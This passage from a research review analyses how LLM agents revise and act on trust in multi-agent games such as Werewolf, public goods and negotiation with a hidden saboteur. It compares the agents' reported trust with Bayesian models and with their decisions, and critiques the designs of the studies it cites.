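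In the public goods game, agents choose how many of their five tokens to put into a shared pool. All the Claude agents broke their first promise, but most kept their promises from the second round on. Trust recovered much more slowly. The table shows the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares them with those of a fixed-rate Bayesian model given promises broken at the same average rates.

| Round | Promises broken | Mean rating | Rating on a 0–1 scale | Fixed-rate model |
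|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.98 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 18% | 2.58 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 16% | 3.25 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 6% | 3.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 6% | 3.87 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 8% | 4.19 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The agents reacted to the first broken promise more strongly than the counting model did, but their ratings nearly matched the model's from round 4 on. Their trust therefore recovered about as slowly as simple counting would produce. That is still too slow for partners that changed after the first round, since promises were kept about 92% of the time by the end.

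In the Diner's Dilemma, where agents split a restaurant bill and each gains by ordering an expensive dish, Claude's ratings lagged further behind the agents' behavior. The agents broke all their promises in round 1 but only 21% in round 10, by which time the mean rating had risen to just 2.92, or 0.48 on the converted scale. The fixed-rate model would have reached 0.69. The wording of the scale may explain part of this gap, because a rating of 1 covers both lying and defecting, and an agent that announces an expensive order and then places it defects without lying.

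In the weakest-link game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, Claude agents kept every promise. Their mean trust rating was 4.93 after round 1 and 5.00 after every later round. An agent that studied each outcome could have given the same ratings as one that always wrote 5, so zero volatility here doesn't show how either would respond to a betrayal.

Llama's ratings in the Diner's Dilemma stayed near the bottom of the scale, averaging 1.07. Its agents broke 98% of their promises, but usually by announcing an expensive dish and ordering a cheap one. They earned 2.99 on average, compared with 2.00 if everyone had ordered the expensive dish. The low ratings accurately reflected the broken promises but would have been a poor indicator of whether the partners were harmful.

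These round averages, like the averaged suspicion in *WOLF*, can hide individual changes, so measuring volatility requires the separate series for each pair of agents.

In some studies, a formula controls part of the revision. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents negotiate over 20 games while one secretly tries to prevent agreement. Under one method, agents report positive and negative observations, and the software combines them using the fixed-rate formula. The formula multiplies older evidence by 0.9 after each game, so evidence from ten games ago has about a third of its original weight. The score can therefore follow a changing partner without an explicit model of the change.

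With this method, agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in about 90% to 95% of assessments. Yet its score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, near the starting value of 0.5, so it barely distinguished the saboteur from a stranger. Honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents reported much less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the others.

The other two methods combine 70% of the old score with 30% of a new assessment. If an agent trusts a partner at 0.9 and then gives it the worst possible assessment, the formula lowers trust to 0.63. The agent judges the partner's behaviour, but the weights the researchers chose limit how much one assessment can change the score.

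### Following the speaker or the content

An agent may also revise its trust in another agent because of what a third one says. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured this in 200 seven-player games of Werewolf. They selected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them, then tested 40 configurations of open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, as villagers hearing those messages.

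Each model first rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). After seeing the message and its own earlier ratings, it reported how far its view of each player had shifted, again from −3 to +3. Direct accusations raised suspicion of the target by an average of 0.98 points when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when the accuser was on the wolves' side. Milder suspicions had about half the effect. The table groups the shifts by how much the model trusted the accuser beforehand.

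| Observer's earlier view of the accuser | Shift against target, village-side accuser | Shift against target, wolf-side accuser | Wolf-side accuser, models of 30 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.12 |

Accusations from trusted villagers and trusted wolves produce equal shifts, but this does not establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models accept accusations from trusted players without allowing for mistakes or deception. An observer that has mistaken a wolf for a villager has no reason to treat the two accusations differently unless their content reveals the wolf. The observer's mistake may have been trusting the wolf earlier. To show that a shift of almost one point is too large, researchers would also need to know how often trusted accusers are right.

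When a distrusted wolf-side player accused someone, models with up to 4 billion parameters still became 0.30 points more suspicious of the target and 0.56 points less suspicious of the accuser. The largest models became slightly less suspicious of the target and 0.47 points more suspicious of the accuser. Larger models therefore made better use of their earlier distrust.

The study's design limits what can be concluded from the shifts. The researchers selected only accusations, so even rational observers could become more suspicious of the targets on average. The steps on the scale are not probabilities, so the shifts cannot be compared directly with Bayes' theorem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing models their earlier ratings may also have anchored their answers.

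A stronger test puts a speaker's record in conflict with what the speaker says. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on question-answering agents in *Epistemic Context Learning*. A model saw five rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. In the test round, the peers switched roles, so following the one with the better record led to the wrong answer.

Two small models, trained to answer correctly after seeing their peers' reasoning, lost little accuracy. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics questions and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding. Both models had mostly ignored their peers' past record and used the current answers, rather than blindly following a trusted speaker. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy fell to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on coding, so it was not simply solving the problems alone.

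In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much weight an agent gives each speaker. They compared agents' beliefs with a two-step rule. Each agent first updates on its own evidence using Bayes' theorem. It then combines its belief with its neighbours' by taking a weighted geometric mean and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

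For a question with two possible answers, this amounts to averaging log-odds. Suppose an agent gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and a neighbour gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the combined odds are √(1 × 9), or 3, so the new belief is 0.75. If the neighbour's weight is only 0.2, the new belief is 0.61. The rule is non-Bayesian because it does not account for how much of the neighbours' evidence is new.

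In the experiment, networks of 12 and 23 agents, all running gpt-oss-120b, had to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a descriptive tag, updated its belief, and then saw its neighbours' beliefs. Averaged over ten runs, the beliefs closely followed the rule's predictions and settled on the right film.

The researchers asked the model separately how strongly each tag pointed to each film and gave all neighbours equal weight, rather than fitting the rule to the belief updates. The close match therefore shows that equal weighting described these agents well, but it does not show that they learned whom to trust.

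Future studies could estimate the weights instead. In the two-answer example, a move from 0.5 to 0.6 would imply a weight of ln 1.5/ln 9, or about 0.18. If a neighbour began making mistakes, its weight should fall. Firsova and colleagues suggest further work on weights that differ or adapt.

### Data that separate the patterns of revision

Overreaction and slow forgiveness both leave trust too low after a failure. To distinguish them from a reasonable response, researchers need the partner's success rate in the rounds that follow. Agents that report trust of 0.5 after a first failure have overreacted if their partners then succeed 85% of the time. Agents are slow to forgive if their trust matches the success rate immediately after the failure but is below it five rounds later.

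Partners in such a test should fail in varied and realistic ways. In Chen's schedule with one failure, D is correct in every game after the first, so any lasting suspicion looks excessive in hindsight. The same suspicion would look justified if a failure always preceded a breakdown.

Varying the number of successes before a failure would show whether agents assume that a partner's reliability is fixed or can change. The fixed-rate model predicts that a failure lowers trust by 0.15 after two successes but only 0.08 after eight. The changing-partner model, starting with even odds that the partner is reliable, predicts a drop of 0.22 after two successes and still 0.19 after a long run of them. Researchers could also tell some agents that the partner's software may change between rounds and tell others that it will not. A rational agent should react more strongly to a failure after a good record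 if change is possible.

Researchers could separate trust in the speaker from attention to content by having speakers with good and bad records present the same messages, some with strong evidence and some with weak evidence. An agent that follows only the speaker would respond to the record but not to the quality of the evidence, while one that follows only the content would do the reverse.

An agent's failure to revise its trust is easiest to detect when a partner's behaviour clearly reverses. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested for a similar failure in Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. The model chose between two options, and partway through, the reward moved from one to the other. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some of its 32 runs they did not shift at all. The test involved a source of rewards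 instead of a partner, but the same design would work for trust, with ratings starting near the middle of the scale so that they could move in either direction.

Repeated runs are necessary because erratic revision can resemble any of these patterns in a single run. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play six-round games in which one player risks points in the hope that the other will return some. In these tests from late 2023 and early 2024, the models' responses to the other player's earlier actions looked mostly random. A single run could have been mistaken for slow forgiveness if trust happened to stay low after a betrayal, or for no revision if it happened to stay high.

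## Whether agents act on the trust they report

An agent can report well-calibrated trust scores and still ignore them when it acts. Reliance is how an agent acts on its trust, such as by voting against a suspect, delegating a job or paying to check a partner's work. Comparing reliance with reported trust is difficult because the report depends partly on how the researcher asks for it.

### How the question shapes the answer

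A trust score can express a probability or an attitude. The prompt in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* defines a score near 1 as meaning that a party "has negotiated reliably and in good faith". This describes past conduct without specifying an event, so researchers cannot grade the score with a Brier score, and agents can interpret it differently. When Grok 4.1 Fast agents chose their own criteria and had guidance on using trust, those told to bargain hard gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while those told to be pragmatic gave it 0.31. The agents' private notes suggest that hard bargainers often took the saboteur's constant rejections as a sign of predictability, while pragmatic agents saw them as unwillingness to cooperate. With a fixed rubric, the average difference between the two roles was at most 0.02 for the reasoning models. Researchers could grade the agents' answers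 if they asked how likely a party is to want the talks to fail.

Researchers could also ask about the behaviour they want to predict, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models playing people of varied ages, politics and personalities in the Trust Game. A player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and may return some. Beforehand, each model predicted how traits such as age would affect behaviour, either by ranking groups by their trust or by estimating the dollars they would send. When both prompts included the game's rules, the median rank correlation between Gemma 2 27B's predictions and its behaviour was 0.40 for trust and 0.83 for dollars. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.00. In all three models, the dollar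 estimates were also further off on the size of the effects than the trust rankings were.

In SocialGrid, a crewmate gives its vote and its trust scores in the same answer. Whichever comes first can influence the other, so the two may agree more closely than if they were asked for separately. Yamin and colleagues ask for the belief and the decision in separate conversations because, in studies with people, stating a belief can change later choices. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) also leaves actions and payoffs out of the belief question and averages five answers, which reduces noise in the reported belief.

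Separate questioning can miss the belief a model acts on, because a model that reasons at length may change its belief before it acts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, copied models after a first stage of reasoning, questioned the copies separately, and found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the models deliberated. Copying the agent's conversation just before the vote and questioning the copy avoids most of this problem.

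Some agents also have a motive to misreport. A werewolf asked in public whom it suspects has good reason to lie, and a seer may hide what it knows to stay alive. Asking in private should weaken this motive, but a model told to play a deceiver may stay in character anyway. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* measures the accuracy of trust using only the private scores of honest parties.

### When a report counts as a belief

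Yamin and colleagues argue that a reported probability describes an agent's belief only if it helps explain the agent's choices. One of their two conditions is that the report must contain everything the agent knows about the fact in question. For example, a crewmate might report a suspicion of 0.4 for each of 100 players, then vote against 50 of them and spare the rest. If 30 of the players it voted against and 10 of those it spared were impostors, its reports are perfectly calibrated, but its votes reflect knowledge missing from its reports.

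Second, an agent's choices must shift systematically with the belief it reports. For example, a crewmate should be more likely to vote against a player it suspects more. An agent that reports and votes at random meets the first condition because its votes reveal nothing, but it fails the second because its votes do not follow its reports.

Neither test assumes that the agent has particular preferences. A cautious crewmate that votes only when its suspicion exceeds 0.7 could pass, and so could a reckless one that votes when it exceeds 0.3. In diagnosis tasks from four areas of medicine, models' decisions revealed some information that their stated probabilities lacked, though only a little for the strongest models.

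Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to many kinds of question. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, including requests for probabilities, verbal ratings, bets and decisions. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects, one of which was the game Werewolf, where the cases came from transcripts of games between frontier models. They statistically inferred a degree of belief from some of a model's answers about a case, then used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, these predictions ordered cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the inferred belief, especially in the most capable models.

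A player may still have good reason to act against its belief. A villager who gives Anna a suspicion score of 0.8 and Ben 0.6 might vote for Ben because nobody else will vote for Anna, and a werewolf might vote against a teammate to look innocent. Yamin and colleagues' tests assume that the value of a choice depends only on the choice and the unknown fact, but the value of these votes also depends on what other players do.

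When an agent acts against its belief, Gao and colleagues distinguish harmful departures from justified and strategic ones, but they have not yet classified departures on a large scale. Smolin and Wilder remove most strategic motives by asking the model whether it would vote to eliminate a player if the current round were the last, though this measures only a hypothetical vote.

### Questionnaires, investments and persuasion

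Stated trust and behaviour diverge most in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, a study by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues that paired each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 with a copy of itself. The study tried 24 ways of building trust, including friendly conversation and instructions describing a long collaboration. It then gave the models 18 questions from a psychological trust scale and 36 investment games, and tested how easily a partner could change a model's answer to a question. The partner's persuasive message was the same whichever trust-building method came before it.

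Building trust generally made the models easier to persuade, but the methods that raised stated trust the most did not change behaviour the most. Across the 24 methods, those that produced higher scores for faith in the partner (one of three parts of the questionnaire) tended to lead models to invest a smaller share of their money in the $1,000 games, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models about their trust may be misleading.

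Most of the 15 correlations between the questionnaire and the behavioural measures are too weak to show a conflict. Only two are stronger than 0.4, roughly the level needed for statistical significance with 24 data points, and both involve the $1,000 games. The correlations also compare ways of building trust, averaged over three models, so they do not show whether an agent invests more in the partners it trusts more.

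The questionnaire is also a poor substitute for a trust score. It covers attitudes, such as whether the model feels secure with its partner. The partner asks the questions, so a model inclined to flatter would give high ratings. Small talk also gives almost no evidence of reliability, so there is no correct level of trust to compare with the ratings or the investments.

### Beliefs calculated outside the model

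Hidden-role games allow a more direct comparison, because an agent's top suspect and its vote both name a player. In Karpov and colleagues' Mafia games, 86.3% of votes matched the voter's latest top suspect. Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 nine-player Werewolf games with one DeepSeek model, and actions matched the top suspect only about 21% of the time when everyone saw the beliefs.

The two figures measure different things because Karpov and colleagues asked the agents for their own suspicions, while Gao and colleagues calculated beliefs outside the model with hand-set rules. After each claim, vote or death, their software adjusts the log-odds of each player's possible roles, giving more weight to credible speakers, and shows the agent a summary. The 21% is therefore the rate at which agents follow advice. It counts only exact matches with the top suspect, so it excludes agents that use the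 summary to narrow their choice to two players.

| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Good-side wins | Separation | Actions matching the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 0.356 | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 0.043 | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 0.803 | 9.2% |

The werewolves' low match rate makes sense because they know their teammates. When only they saw the beliefs, the top suspect was a real werewolf 90% of the time, so attacking that player would have hurt their own side. The good side's 37.0% match rate is a better guide to whether agents use the advice. A random choice would match 12.5% of the time with all eight other players alive, and more often as players die.

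The good players' beliefs were much less informative, with nearly equal probabilities across suspects. Separation is the average werewolf probability given to real werewolves minus the average given to everyone else. At the opening base rate of 3/8, a separation of 0.043 corresponds at best to a belief of 0.402 for every werewolf and 0.359 for every other player. These beliefs have a Brier score of 0.215. The pooled score of 0.160 is lower because it includes the werewolves' knowledge, so it does not show what good players knew at that stage.

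That makes the rise in wins from 20.5% to 39.0% hard to explain. The two groups of 200 games used the same random seeds. The good side won only with beliefs on 58 seeds and only without them on 21, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues note that the good side gained more when only the werewolves saw beliefs than when only the good side did, which is evidence against the idea that beliefs simply help whichever side has them. However, the difference between those two gains is within the margin of error.

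The wording of the prompt could have affected the results. Agents without beliefs received the same prompt with the beliefs removed, and instructions that referred to the missing beliefs may have hampered them. In another 100 games where every agent saw beliefs, run with many more games at once, the good side won only 30.0% of the time. Gao and colleagues plan to test shuffled beliefs, which would show whether the content of the beliefs matters.

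The witch, a player on the good side who can poison a suspect, made fewer mistakes with beliefs. Without them, witches poisoned 22 players on their own side and seven werewolves in 200 games. With beliefs, they poisoned four players on their own side and seven werewolves. The numbers are small, but poisoning is irreversible, so restraint is valuable when the evidence is weak.

A stronger instruction to follow the top suspect raised the match rate only from 25% to 28%. The good side won 36.2% of games instead of 41.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. When several players are almost equally suspicious, an agent has little reason to favor the one ranked first.

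### Knowing the saboteur but rejecting the deal

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* includes the kind of control that the Werewolf study lacks. A deal needs four of the five votes, so the saboteur cannot block one alone, and every game has deals that all four honest parties could accept. Some agents also receive guidance on using their trust scores, such as to doubt the motives of low-scoring parties and not to wait for a vote that will never come.

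The table shows how often Grok agents reached agreement in games with one hard bargainer. In the middle column, guided agents received the scores that unguided agents had formed.

| How agents formed trust | No guidance | Guidance with the unguided agents' scores | Guidance throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported evidence and a fixed formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
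| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

With the same scores, guidance raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. The unguided agents therefore had useful information they didn't use, and the paper calls this loss the trust–agreement gap. In games with two hard bargainers, the gain was only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

Agents without trust scores agreed in 45.5% of the games with one hard bargainer. Guided agents agreed in 49.0% when every score was 0.5 and in 55.5% when the scores were random. The improvement with random scores could be due to chance, or the guidance may encourage agents to settle regardless of the scores. Scores based on the agents' own criteria added another 13 percentage points, more than chance would explain, so the content of the scores mattered.

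Agents also accepted offers from trusted parties more often than offers from distrusted parties, by 9 to 40 percentage points. This comparison includes only offers that were better for the voter than no deal. In most conditions, the distrusted party was usually the saboteur, whose offers may have been less attractive. Checking whether acceptance also followed the random scores would separate the effect of trust from the effect of the offer.

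Many talks failed because agents did not work out what their trust judgements implied for their own votes. If the saboteur is certain to reject a deal, it can pass only if all four honest parties accept it, so each of their votes is decisive. In about 90% of the failed games that Gemini 2.5 Flash played with trust scores and two hard bargainers, one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that every honest party could have accepted. Agents that blocked such a deal had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that their own vote was decisive.

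### Regret when the best decision is known

In Werewolf and in these negotiations, the best move is rarely certain, so it is hard to tell whether an agent was right to act against its trust. Chu and Huang avoid this problem with 324 scenarios whose rules specify how partners behave and what every action costs. They can therefore calculate the best decision at each of three stages and measure regret:

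regret = expected cost of the chosen action − expected cost of the best action

Both costs include the later stages and assume the best choices from then on.

In one scenario, a model must complete a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner or pay for a guaranteed backup. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. If it is good, it succeeds at X jobs 90% of the time; if not, 30%. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, making it good or bad with equal probability.

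If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises to 0.875, and the software change then lowers it to 0.725. The partner's chance of success on the last job is therefore 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275, or 0.735. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265, or 3.18, while the backup costs 3.50. Buying the backup would mean a regret of 0.32. If the partner instead fails at the first job, its chance of success on the last is only 0.51. Delegating then has an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup is the better choice.

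Decision accuracy for the seven models ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy treats small and large errors alike, so Chu and Huang also measure regret, which is how far the chosen action falls short of the best one, and divide it by the difference between the worst and best available actions. This normalised regret averaged 0.2% for Sol and 8.0% for Haiku. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash (90.1% against 93.2%) but had lower normalised regret (1.2% against 3.7%). At least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors were answers that the software could not read, so its accuracy understates its judgement.

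The models often paid for needless checks. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners or sources before deciding whether to replace one of them. A test is worth buying only if the result could change a later decision and the expected benefit exceeds the fee. Skipping the test was best in 32 scenarios, but the models bought 108 tests in those scenarios, 61 of which had no benefit even before the fee. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later expected costs by only 0.046. Chen used frequent checking as a sign of low trust in the escape game, but it can also come from misjudging what a check is worth.

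Models could also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In a contract scenario, the best choice is to keep the default contract after a partner passes a quality check and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They became more cautious when the partner failed, but paid for too much protection in both cases.

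To test whether errors came from wrong beliefs or wrong decisions, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's hidden states. Among decisions with the same history and readable answers, Haiku corrected six errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four and made three. Across all seven models, 18 of 396 decisions improved and 10 worsened.

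Exact probabilities can correct a mistake in updating, but the model must still work out what each action will cost over the remaining stages. It may still look only at the next step, or make a new mistake in combining the probabilities with the costs. The experiment does not show which happened. Each scenario ran only once per condition, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the changes in both directions. Most decisions were already correct without the probabilities, which left little room for improvement.

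### Decisions that need probabilities or only rankings

A correct ranking is enough when an agent must choose one player and the stakes are the same for every choice. A villager who must vote and wants only the best chance of hitting a werewolf should pick its top suspect, whether its suspicion of that player is 0.3 or 0.9. Rankings were also useful in the negotiations with two hard bargainers. Guided Grok agents agreed in 50.5% of games when they used the fixed formula, which usually ranked the saboteur last but kept its score near 0.5. They agreed about as often with the rubric (52.0%) or their own criteria (53.5%).

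Calibration matters when an agent must decide whether to act. The test decisions in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* depend on a probability threshold. For example, an agent that can pay 100 to avoid a possible loss of 400 should pay if the loss is more than 25% likely.

SocialGrid's training reward creates a similar threshold. If a crewmate thinks a player is an impostor with probability p, the expected reward for voting against that player is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2. If skipping earns nothing, the crewmate should vote only when p exceeds 0.4. A crewmate that assigns 0.2 to every impostor and 0.1 to every other crewmate would therefore never vote, even though it ranks the players perfectly. Decisions about poisoning a suspect, delegating a job or paying for a check also depend on how large the probability is.

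Smolin and Wilder found that a weaker model's answers to different questions sometimes reflect the same belief, even though the numerical scale changes with the framing. Such a model might rank players consistently but accept a bet that a player is guilty and refuse to vote against that player when the stakes are equivalent.

When partners affect the outcome differently, an agent also has to consider the consequences of each choice. In one of Chu and Huang's assembly scenarios, support would raise one partner's success rate by 0.225 and the other's by 0.158. Supporting the second partner still gave a lower expected total cost, 12.39 instead of 14.31, because of how the later jobs used the two contributions.

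The harm from a calibration error depends on whether it changes the decision. In the delegation example, the backup costs 3.5 and a failure costs 12, so delegating the last job is better when trust exceeds 1 − 3.5/12, or about 0.708. The correct trust score after an initial success is 0.735. An agent that reported 0.95 would be far too confident but would still delegate correctly. One that reported 0.70 would be off by only 0.035 but would buy the backup, at an extra expected cost of 0.32.
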